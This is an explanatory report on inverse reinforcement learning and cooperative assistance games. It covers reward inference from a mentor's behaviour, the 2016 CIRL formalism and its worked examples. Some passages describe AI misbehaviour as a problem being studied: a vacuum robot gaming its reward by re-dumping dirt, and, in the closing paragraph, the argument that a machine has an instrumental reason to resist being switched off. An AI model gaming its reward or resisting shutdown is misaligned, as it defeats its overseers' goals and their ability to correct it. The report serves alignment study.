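# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and learning human preferences from a mentor

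## Inferring a reward function from behaviour, 1998 to 2015

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that helps a person without knowing at first what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described it as a game between a human and a machine in which both players score by the human's standard, which only the human knows. Researchers now usually call it the assistance game. It grew out of nearly two decades of work on the narrower task of inferring what someone wants by watching her act.

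Both address the problem of value alignment, which is how to make a machine pursue what the people it works for actually want. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an early statement of the problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). If a machine acts too fast for anyone to step in once it has started, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country.

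The owner of Wiener's factory made the usual mistake of writing down one thing he cared about, output, and leaving out another, customers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook case in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again.

The robot is very good at the task its designer wrote down, so it has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, puts online recommendation systems in the same class. Their designers set them to maximise engagement, and some of the most engaging content turned out to be polarising or addictive. He expects progress in AI to make such errors more harmful, because people will put more capable systems to more consequential uses, and a stronger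 optimiser exploits any gap between the written and intended objectives more thoroughly.

Even for everyday tasks, it is hard to write a good objective by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) describe how a driver trades off many factors, including distance from the car in front, the kerb and pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A written objective needs an exact weight for each factor. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither believed he could specify the weights with any confidence. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, makes the same point to students at Brown University by asking what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

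### The decision models

The methods below use the terms of a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step decisions under chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. A higher total reward means a better outcome. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less.

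Suppose a woman is standing in a kitchen doorway. One step takes her to the middle of the room. From there, a step left takes her to the kettle, a step right takes her to the coffee machine, and either step ends the episode. That makes four states. If she is a tea drinker, the step to the kettle earns a reward of 1 and every other step earns 0.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. "Walk to the middle, then step left" is one. The value of a state under a policy π is the discounted reward that the policy can expect to collect from there on:

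$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

With γ at 0.9, the middle of the kitchen is worth 1 to a tea drinker who follows this policy, and the doorway, one step further from the tea, is worth 0.9. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the middle of the kitchen, Q is 1 for the step left and 0 for the step right. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q in every state.

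A machine in the corner can see where she stands but not which drink she prefers. It faces a partially observed MDP, or POMDP, in which part of the state is hidden and the machine has only observations that bear on it. The machine can keep a belief, which is a probability distribution over the hidden part, here perhaps 0.5 for tea and 0.5 for coffee. Hadfield-Menell recounts a classic result that an optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, however long the history of observations. POMDPs are harder to solve than ordinary MDPs, which have efficient algorithms. They belong to a class (PSPACE-complete) for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

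### Copying a mentor or inferring her reward

If nobody can write the reward function down, a machine might still learn from someone who does the task well. This report calls that person the mentor, though papers also use demonstrator, expert or teacher. The machine can learn from the mentor in two ways. In imitation learning, it learns the mentor's policy directly, usually by fitting a map from the states the mentor was in to the actions the mentor took. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), it infers the reward function that would explain the mentor's actions, then computes its own policy from that reward.

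Copying a policy and inferring a reward can lead to different behaviour when circumstances change. Suppose the machine has watched the tea drinker step left every morning, and then someone swaps the kettle and the coffee machine. If it copied her policy, it still steps left and ends up with coffee, but if it inferred a reward for tea, it works out a new policy and steps right. Abbeel and Ng make the same argument about driving, where replaying a good driver's path is useless because the other cars are in different places each time. The crudest imitator in their experiments repeats the mentor's action in any state where it has already seen her and moves at random everywhere else. Their case for inferring the reward starts from a presupposition of the field of reinforcement learning, that the reward function is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

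That assumption holds only if the machine infers the right reward. "She likes tea" and "she likes the left side of the room" explain those mornings equally well, but the second fails after the swap, just as the copied policy does. As Lazzati and Metelli note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, many reward functions explain the same demonstrations, and they may recommend different behaviour in a new environment. Much of the history of IRL consists of proposals for dealing with this ambiguity.

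### Which rewards fit the behaviour

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in three pages at a conference on learning theory. According to the forum LessWrong, his motives included that the reward functions of people and animals cannot be observed directly, and that a machine learning a task from a demonstrator could use the demonstrator's reward function as an intermediate step. The idea was therefore partly scientific from the start. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples of behaviour that IRL might explain.

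Two years later came the first algorithms. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate the derivation in a convenient form. Let r be a list of rewards, one for each state, and relabel the actions so that the mentor's choice is always a\*. Write P for the table of transition probabilities under an action. If she keeps to her policy, the values of the states satisfy v = r + γP<sub>a\*</sub>v, which rearranges to v = (I − γP<sub>a\*</sub>)<sup>−1</sup>r, with I the identity matrix. For her policy to be optimal, her action must lead, in every state, to a future at least as good as any other action would:

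$$(P_{a^*} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a^*})^{-1} r \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

These are linear inequalities in r, so they are easy to work with, but they are also very weak. In the kitchen, they require only that the reward at the kettle be at least as high as the reward at the coffee machine. Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy this, as do 5 and 4, or 0 and 0. Any constant reward, including zero everywhere, fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than any other and every policy is optimal.

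Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by heuristics. Among the rewards that make the mentor's behaviour optimal, they choose one that maximises the margin by which the mentor's action beats the next best action, summed over states, minus a penalty for the size of the rewards. The penalty favours solutions that are zero in most states, and a cap on the size of any reward keeps the margin from growing without limit. The result is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The weight of the penalty still has to be chosen, and Zhu and colleagues show that if it is heavy enough, the best solution is again zero everywhere.

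With a sensible setting, the method can work well. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16-by-16 grid in which one move in ten is in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (a random guess would score about 0), and the policy it implied agreed with the mentor's in 94% of squares. But the program was given the mentor's complete and faultless policy, which no observer of a real person has. When a mentor switches between conflicting goals, the zero reward tends to be the only one that satisfies the inequalities. Zhu and colleagues propose dividing the mentor's behaviour into stretches and fitting a separate reward to each.

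A wide margin is not obviously a sign of the true reward, because people often choose between options that are nearly as good as each other. Someone who makes tea, for example, might have been almost as happy with coffee. The heuristic selects one reward function but provides no reason to trust it over the other candidates.

### Matching the mentor without knowing her reward

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do without the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ might record whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane, and only the weights w are unknown. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, is the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to run up. If a policy's totals lie within a distance ε of the mentor's, its value lies within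 ε of hers for every set of weights of bounded size, including the true one:

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \|w\| \, \|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \le \varepsilon$$

The machine can try to match the mentor's feature totals without determining the reward weights. The algorithm starts with a random policy. It then looks for weights under which the mentor outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give her a margin above ε. Then either a person picks an acceptable policy from the collection, or the machine mixes several so that their average feature totals match hers.

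Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and they give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough for the guarantee to hold with high probability. The formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features, a γ of 0.9, 95% confidence and a tolerated shortfall of a tenth of the greatest possible total. This is a worst-case bound, and real tasks may need far fewer.

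Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may never recover the mentor's reward, but they guarantee performance close to hers, as measured by that unknown reward. This is a strong guarantee, but it gives up part of what made IRL attractive. A mentor's bad habits affect her feature totals, and a machine that matches those totals has no basis for doing better than she does. If the reward depends on something outside the list of features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to what is missing.

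The matching is also ambiguous. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out that many policies produce the same feature totals. They add that when the mentor behaves imperfectly, matching her may require a mixture of policies, and there is no rule for choosing among the many mixtures that would match.

### A probability for every reward

The approach that later work on assistance took up was to stop choosing a single reward. Ramachandran and Amir showed in 2007 how to combine prior knowledge with the evidence of the mentor's actions into a probability distribution over reward functions. This is Bayesian IRL. It needs a model of how likely a person is to take each action if a given reward is hers, and the model they used allows for mistakes. Write θ for the reward parameter, the unknown quantity that fixes which of the possible reward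 functions is the mentor's. Then

$$P(a \mid s, \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, Q(s, a; \theta)\big)$$

The person is exponentially more likely to take better actions, and β measures how reliably she chooses them. At β = 0 she acts at random, and in the limit as β grows she always takes the best action. This model of human error is called Boltzmann rationality.

Back in the kitchen, the machine assigns 0.5 to tea and 0.5 to coffee. The woman is in the middle of the room. A step towards the tea is worth 1 to a tea drinker and 0 to a coffee drinker, and the step towards the coffee has the values the other way round. She steps towards the tea. If she is a tea drinker, the model gives that step a probability of e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + 1), and if she is a coffee drinker, 1/(e<sup>β</sup> + 1). With β at 1 these are 0.73 and 0.27. Bayes' rule multiplies each by its prior and rescales the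 results to add up to one:

$$P(\text{tea} \mid \text{step}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.27} = 0.73$$

With β at 3, the same step raises the probability of tea to 0.95. Only the assumption about how reliably the woman chooses has changed. At β = 1, the machine would have to see her make the same choice on three separate mornings to reach 0.95. If β = 1 describes her correctly but the designer has set β to 3, the machine will assign tea far too high a probability after one step.

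The Bayesian treatment also makes the zero reward much less of a problem. The zero reward corresponds to a third hypothesis, that she has no preference and chooses each step at random, so a step towards the tea has a probability of 0.5. If all three hypotheses have a prior of one third and β = 3, one such step leaves "no preference" at one third and raises tea to 0.64. After five mornings of tea in a row, tea has a probability of 0.96. The zero reward is still compatible with everything she does, but it becomes less probable because it predicts her choices less well than the tea hypothesis does.

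This approach has two drawbacks. The first is computing time, because the machine must solve an MDP for each candidate reward to work out how the mentor would have behaved under it. Hadfield-Menell explains that Ramachandran and Amir limited this time by moving through the candidates in small changes and reusing most of the previous solution each time. The second drawback is that the approach depends on the model of the person. Hadfield-Menell notes that with enough data the machine can learn how the environment works, but it cannot learn the goal without some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour. Later papers examine this limit formally.

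### Whole routes instead of single steps

Ziebart and colleagues kept the idea that better choices are exponentially more likely and applied it to entire paths. Among all the probability distributions over paths that reproduce the mentor's feature totals, they choose the one with maximum entropy, which means the one that shows no preference beyond what the totals require. Where the outcomes of actions are certain, this gives a path ζ with feature counts f<sub>ζ</sub> the probability

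$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where θ now stands for the feature weights and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To learn the weights, the program compares the mentor's feature counts with the counts that the current weights predict, moves the weights in the direction of the difference, and stops when the two agree.

The model's predictions depend on whether the exponential applies to steps or to paths. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. A model of single steps gives each of the two options at the first junction a probability of one half, then splits one of those halves between the two routes that share a road, so the routes get 50%, 25% and 25%. The maximum-entropy model, which applies the exponential to paths, gives each route a third. In the step-by-step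 model, the probability of a route depends on how many turnings lie along it, and the best route overall may not be the most probable.

The maximum-entropy model was tested on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. It represented the road network with over 300,000 states. Given only the start and end of a trip it had not seen, the model predicted a route that shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The best step-by-step model reached 77.7%, a margin-based method 75.3%, and a planner that takes the fastest road 72.4%. The maximum-entropy model's lead over the step-by-step model was statistically significant but small. The test also measured only prediction. A reward that predicts taxi drivers' routes may reflect their professional habits as well as any goals they would endorse.

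### A helper with a hidden goal to infer

Ziebart and colleagues also proposed using the same model during a trip, to infer the driver's destination from the first part of the route. A system could then, for example, warn her of a traffic jam ahead without asking where she is going. The system would help the person while she is still doing her task. In earlier work, the machine mostly observed first and acted later, on its own.

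In 2014, Fern and colleagues formalised this kind of help as the hidden-goal MDP, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe in their survey of earlier work. It is a POMDP in which the hidden part of the state is the person's goal. The machine acts alongside the person, updates its belief about the goal, and chooses the actions that help most given that belief.

In the kitchen example, suppose the machine can switch on the kettle or the coffee machine for her. The right choice is worth 1 to her, the wrong one −2, and doing nothing 0. If p is the probability that she wants tea, switching on the kettle has an expected value of p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two thirds. Before she moves, p is 0.5, so the machine should wait. After she takes one step towards the tea, p is 0.73, even for the less reliable mentor, so the machine should switch on the kettle.

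In this model the woman is part of the environment. A fixed rule connects her goal to her steps, just as a fixed rule connects the kettle's switch to the temperature of the water. The machine can learn from her steps, but she never picks a step because of what the machine will learn from it. A real person who noticed the machine hesitating might point at the kettle, or walk towards it a little more deliberately than she needed to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the key difference in their own model is that the human is a second decision-maker with a reason to teach.

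## The cooperative game between human and assistant, 2016

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin their 2016 paper with two objections to the idea that value alignment only requires a machine to watch a person, infer her reward function and act on it. They illustrate both objections with examples about coffee.

A machine running IRL can infer from people's behaviour in the morning that they strongly want coffee. If it adopts the human's reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself, which doesn't help the human. A simple fix is to give the machine one permanent objective, to maximise reward for the human, and have it use what it learns about her only to pursue that objective better.

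The other objection is that efficient behaviour is a poor way to teach. IRL assumes that the human does her task as well as she can while the machine watches. But someone who wanted the machine to make good coffee would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do if the pot has been left on the heating plate. The machine might ask what the button with the steam symbol is for, or make a few bad cups under her guidance. All of this delays the coffee, and standard IRL doesn't allow for it.

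Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that a model of value alignment should include both parties as decision-makers with a common score.

### The elements of the game

A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, or assistance game, has two players, a human (H) and an assistant (R, for "robot", the usual word in the early papers). Its formal definition is a list of elements:

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

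The kitchen from the previous section can serve as an example. The woman is the human, and the machine in the corner is the assistant.

| Element | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | The states of the world, which both players see | Where she stands (middle, kettle or coffee machine) and which machines are on |
| A<sup>H</sup> | The human's actions | Step left, step right, stay put |
| A<sup>R</sup> | The assistant's actions | Switch on the kettle, switch on the coffee machine, do nothing |
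| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | A step left from the middle takes her to the kettle |
| Θ | The possible reward parameters. Only the human sees the true one, θ, and it never changes | Tea or coffee |
| R | The reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ. Both players receive the same amount | 1 when she reaches her drink, a further 1 if the assistant switches on the right machine, −2 if it switches on the wrong one |
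| P<sub>0</sub> | The probabilities of the starting state and of θ, which both players know | She starts in the middle with both machines off, and tea and coffee have a probability of 0.5 each |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.9 |

The game begins with a random draw from P<sub>0</sub>. Suppose the draw makes her a tea drinker. Only she learns this. Both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. She steps left. The assistant waits, as before, because it still assigns equal probability to tea and coffee. Both players earn 1 because she has reached her drink. Each sees what the other did, T gives the next state, and a new round starts.

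The assistant earns the reward but does not observe it, so its policy can depend only on the states and actions so far. If it could see the reward, it could switch on a machine at random and learn from the result which drink the human wanted. The human's policy can depend on the same history and on θ.

The conclusion the assistant should draw from her step depends on her policy. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β at 1 and considers only the value of her own step, the probability of tea rises to 0.73, as before. If the two of them have agreed that she will step left only when she wants tea, it rises to 1. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which still uses essentially the 2016 definition but has the players take turns, describes the dependence of the assistant's belief change on the human's whole policy, as well as on the action it sees, as a distinctive feature of assistance games.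 She can choose a policy that makes her goal easy to infer, whereas the hidden-goal model of 2014 fixed the rule connecting her goal to her steps.

The human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn, even though the definition of the game requires neither. They share the same reward, which increases when the assistant serves the human better. Research on optimal teaching had treated efficient learning as the goal. In an assistance game, teaching is worthwhile only to the extent that it raises the total reward, so a human with little to gain from a better-informed assistant will not bother to teach it.

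Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs pay so that an employee will work for the employer's profit. Employees have desires of their own, which the pay must overcome. The assistant has none, so the two players differ only in that the human alone knows θ. This convenient assumption means that someone has already built a machine whose sole objective is the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be. It also means that the human knows exactly what she wants from the start and never changes her mind.

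### One planner for two players

A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player. Because the players share a reward, an optimal pair can be defined as one that has the highest expected total reward. An optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

Finding such a pair could have required an impractical amount of computation. The assistance game belongs to a broad class of problems called decentralised POMDPs, in which several actors pursue a common goal and each sees only part of the situation. Each actor must therefore form beliefs about what the others have seen, including what they believe about that actor in turn. These problems are NEXP-complete, and general methods for solving them take time that is doubly exponential in the size of the problem. A doubly exponential quantity grows like 2 to the power of 2<sup>n</sup>,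 which is more than four billion when n is 5.

The assistance game is easier because the only private information is θ, which the human knows and which never changes. Both players see everything else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take advantage of this with a method from control theory. In *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012), Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had shown how to replace a team of decision-makers with a single imaginary coordinator that sees only what all of them see. Because the coordinator doesn't have a player's private information, it gives her a rule that specifies what to do for each value that information could take.

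In the kitchen, the coordinator sees where the woman is and which machines are on, but does not know which drink she wants. Each round, it gives the assistant an action, such as "do nothing", and the woman a decision rule, such as "if you want tea, step left; if you want coffee, step right". She follows the rule for the drink she wants. The coordinator sees which way she steps and updates its belief about θ.

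The coordinator is a single actor that sees only part of the state, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state combines the world state and θ, which gives |S| × |Θ| possibilities. The kitchen has 12 world states (three places to stand, with each of two machines on or off) and two drinks, so the POMDP has 24 hidden states. In a general decentralised problem, the hidden state would also have to include each actor's history of observations, which grows every round.

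Hadfield-Menell proves that any pair of policies for the two players can be translated into an equivalent policy for the coordinator, and vice versa. The assistant has no private information, so the coordinator can work out what the assistant would do and prescribe that. For the human, it can prescribe the rule "for each θ, do what your policy would do at this point". In the other direction, both players see everything that the coordinator sees, so each can work out its own instructions and follow them without an actual coordinator.

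The assistant's belief about θ is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning it contains everything in the history that matters for acting well. An optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, and the coordinator's belief is the same as the assistant's because both see the same things, including the world state. So there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's action depends only on the state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on the state, the assistant's belief and θ. An assistant that has watched someone for a year can discard the record of what she did, as long as it keeps its current probabilities. The human can track the assistant's belief because she knows the prior and has seen all of its evidence.

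The number of hidden states stays small, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of possible θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the count as |A<sup>H</sup>|<sup>|Θ|</sup> × |A<sup>R</sup>|, because the coordinator must choose a human action for every possible θ as well as an action for the assistant. The kitchen game has 3² × 3 = 27 actions. With ten drinks on the menu and everything else the same, it would have 177,147. Exact POMDP methods take time exponential in the number of actions, so in 2016 the reduction was usable only for very small games. The 2018 paper removed the exponential term, which made larger games practical.

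The result also depends on coordination before the game, because an optimal pair is the best the players could achieve if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to programming both players and that programming the human may be impossible, but they suggest that the calculation could still help train people to be better teachers. Malik and colleagues add that the assistant's half of the solution is optimal only if the human always acts optimally, and they cite cognitive science research showing that people often do not.

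### Apprenticeship as a game in two phases

The game can also represent ordinary learning from demonstrations, which lets us ask whether the usual kind of demonstration works well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an apprenticeship game as an assistance game with a learning phase, in which the players take turns, and a deployment phase, in which the assistant acts alone.

The deployment phase is simpler to analyse because the assistant will get no further evidence about θ and so has no reason to experiment. It should act as if θ were equal to its average under the current belief. When the reward is linear in θ, this works because the expected reward of any plan equals the reward the plan would earn at the average θ. The result extends one that Ramachandran and Amir had proved for Bayesian IRL.

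Most earlier methods assumed that, in the learning phase, the human takes whatever action earns her the most reward at that moment, as if no assistant were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption demonstration by expert. If it holds, the assistant's best response, meaning the policy that earns the most given hers, is to use IRL to form a belief about θ and then act on the average θ under that belief. Classic IRL is therefore the right approach within the game when the human ignores the assistant.

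Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some apprenticeship games, the human should not ignore the assistant. In these games, if the assistant plays its best response to an expert demonstrator, the human's best response is to stop acting as one. The theorem is only that such games exist, so one example is enough to prove it.

### Paperclips and staples

In the office supplies example, the human acts once and then the assistant acts once. The human can make two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The assistant can make 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The assistant starts out believing that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

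An expert demonstrator considers only the value of the two items she makes herself. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is always worth 1. She therefore makes staples when θ is below 0.5 and paperclips when it is above. She makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, which has probability zero under a uniform prior.

Suppose the assistant sees two staples and assumes she is an expert. It concludes that θ lies between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. At that average, 90 staples are worth 67.5, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 22.5, so the assistant makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, two paperclips lead it to make 90 paperclips. If it saw one of each, it would conclude that θ was 0.5. Then 90 of either kind would be worth 45 and 50 of each would be worth 50, so it would make 50 of each.

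The human knows all this. Russell (2019), in *Provably Beneficial AI*, a set of lecture slides, uses the case of a human with θ at 0.49, who slightly prefers staples. Her options are:

| She makes | Worth now | The assistant then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

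The expert chooses to make two staples, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.10 later. Two staples would have honestly expressed her preference, but the assistant would have inferred that she cared much more for staples than she does.

The same comparison shows how far from 0.5 she should go on making one of each. Two staples lead to 92 staples in all, worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. She is indifferent when

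$$92(1 - \theta) = 51 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.446$$

By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92, or about 0.554. Her best response is to make two staples below the lower threshold, two paperclips above the upper one, and one of each in between.

The assistant has no reason to respond differently once she does this. If she makes one of each, it can infer that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554. The average is still 0.5, so it still makes 50 of each. If she makes two staples, the average is about 0.22, so making 90 staples is an even better choice than before. Each policy is a best response to the other, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that this pair is the optimal equilibrium.

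The thresholds also show that the human gives up some reward when she teaches the assistant. An assistant that knew θ would make the mixed batch for any θ between 4/9 (about 0.444) and 5/9, where 50 is more than both 90(1 − θ) and 90θ. The human signals for the mixed batch over a slightly narrower range. At θ = 0.445, the mixed batch is worth 0.05 more to her than 90 staples, but to signal for it she would have to make one paperclip and one staple, which are worth 0.11 less to her than two staples. She therefore makes two staples and accepts the wrong batch.

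The benefit is small in this game. Only about 11% of the possible values of θ lie between the thresholds, and the gain for any one of them is at most 5. The expert demonstrator earns an average total of 69.00 over the uniform prior, and the teaching human earns 69.27. The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but it gives no reason to think they are usually much worse.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude from this that designers should expect experienced users of such systems to give demonstrations that help the machine learn quickly, even when other demonstrations would earn more reward. A system built on the expert assumption will then be wrong about its users. As a reminder of how wrong assumptions about users can affect software, the paper cites the investigation of the Therac-25 accidents, in which a radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses. In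 the office supplies game the wrong assumption does no harm, because an assistant that sees one of each mistakenly concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 but still makes the right batch.

### A test with simulated teachers

To measure the effect of teaching in a larger problem, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot moving around a grid. In the first half of each game, the human steers while the assistant watches. The assistant then starts from a random square and steers on its own. The reward of a square depends on its distance from a few fixed points, whose positions both players know. Each point contributes one feature, and θ lists the features' weights, which are drawn at random between −1 and 1. The assistant learns by the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues.

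They could solve the office supplies game by checking every possibility, but the grid was too large for that, so they used an approximation to the human's best response. It relies on the result of Abbeel and Ng that policies with the same feature totals have the same value. The simulated human first works out φ<sub>θ</sub>, the feature totals that the assistant would expect from a person with her weights. She then chooses the path τ that does best by

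$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta \, \|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2$$

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the path, so θ · φ(τ) is the reward she collects while demonstrating. The rest of the expression penalizes totals that differ from what the assistant would expect. η sets how much reward she will give up for a clearer lesson, and the researchers tuned it before the games began.

Suppose there are two areas of high reward, one slightly better than the other. An expert goes straight to the better one and stays there, so the assistant learns where the maximum is but little else. Under the maximum-entropy model, a person who likes both areas will, on average, spend time in both, so a path that stays in one is evidence that the other is worth little. The instructive human visits both, and the assistant infers a reward function much closer to hers.

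The experiment used 3 features in one setting and 10 in the other. In each setting, it tested the expert and the instructive human on the same 500 random sets of weights. The main measure was regret, defined as how much more reward the assistant would have earned if it had known θ instead of relying on its estimate.

| Measure (lower is better) | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
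|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between the paths predicted by the true and inferred rewards | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between the true and inferred weights | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instruction removed nearly all of the regret with three features and about three quarters with ten, although in the ten-feature case the inferred weights were only slightly more accurate than before. As in the office supplies game, an assistant can be wrong about θ and still do the right thing if its errors do not affect its choices.

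A further test varied β, which sets how rational the assistant expects the human to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate value, even though a higher β let the machine learn more from a single step in the earlier kitchen calculation. Hadfield-Menell explains that an assistant with β near zero expects random movement and learns nothing from what it sees. An assistant with a very high β expects exactly the best path, but many reward functions share the same best path, so the human cannot show which one is hers. She has more ways to show it when the assistant allows for some error.

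These are large effects, but the conditions favoured them. The human was simulated, knew her own reward weights exactly, and could calculate what the assistant would expect of her. Regret covered only the reward the assistant earned after the demonstration, not any reward the human gave up during it. The experiment shows how much an ideal teacher could add to an ordinary IRL system; experiments on how real people teach came later. The assistant was an ordinary IRL learner that treated every demonstration as an expert's. Research from 2017 onwards examined assistants that expect to be taught.

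### The coordination problem

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" notes in a footnote that a game may have several optimal pairs of policies, and leaves this problem to future work. Its conclusion returns to the problem and calls for research on how two independent actors could arrive at compatible policies.

In the office supplies game, the players can do badly if they follow different equilibria. Suppose they both use the opposite of the ordinary code, so the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips. A human with θ at 0.1, who strongly prefers staples, makes two paperclips, receives 90 staples and earns 81.2. The ordinary code would have earned her 82.8. The opposite code is slightly worse, but it is still an equilibrium, because a player who abandoned it alone would lose heavily. If she uses the ordinary code while the assistant uses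 the opposite one, she makes two staples, receives 90 paperclips and earns 10.8.

Hadfield-Menell later proved in his thesis that players can get stuck in an equilibrium that is not the best one. In his example, a human demonstrates a route across a grid where she cannot show her attitude to lava by walking on it or around it. She is equally likely to like or dislike lava, and several routes are equally good either way. If she picks one of these at random, her choice carries no information about her attitude, so the assistant ignores it and later has to guess. Since the assistant ignores her choice, she has no reason to choose more carefully. They would do better if she used one route to signal that she likes lava and another to signal that she doesn't, and her route would be no worse. But either route could carry either meaning, and if the human and the assistant settled on opposite conventions,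 the assistant would guess wrong every time.

The paper ends with the hope that people will design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Its theorems do not establish this, because they describe what a well-coordinated pair would do but don't explain how a person and a machine that had never met would become well coordinated.

Ten years later, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave a partial answer. It studies a repeated game in which each player learns by its own algorithm, without a central planner. The human sees a hidden state of the world, and the assistant sees only her actions. Over many rounds, the pair is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would have earned. The upper bound on their total shortfall from that level grows roughly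 as T<sup>3/4</sup> over T rounds, so playing sixteen times as many rounds roughly halves the bound per round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The assistant can use any algorithm from a broad standard family (those with "no regret"), but the human has to follow a prescribed algorithm, which a real person may not do.

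## Uncertainty as a reason to accept being switched off, 2016 onwards

If a machine starts doing the wrong thing, the people in charge of it can try to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to a 1951 radio lecture in which Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. This works only if the machine lets them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to protect itself, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Russell made the same point with the phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine doesn't need a survival instinct to have this reason.

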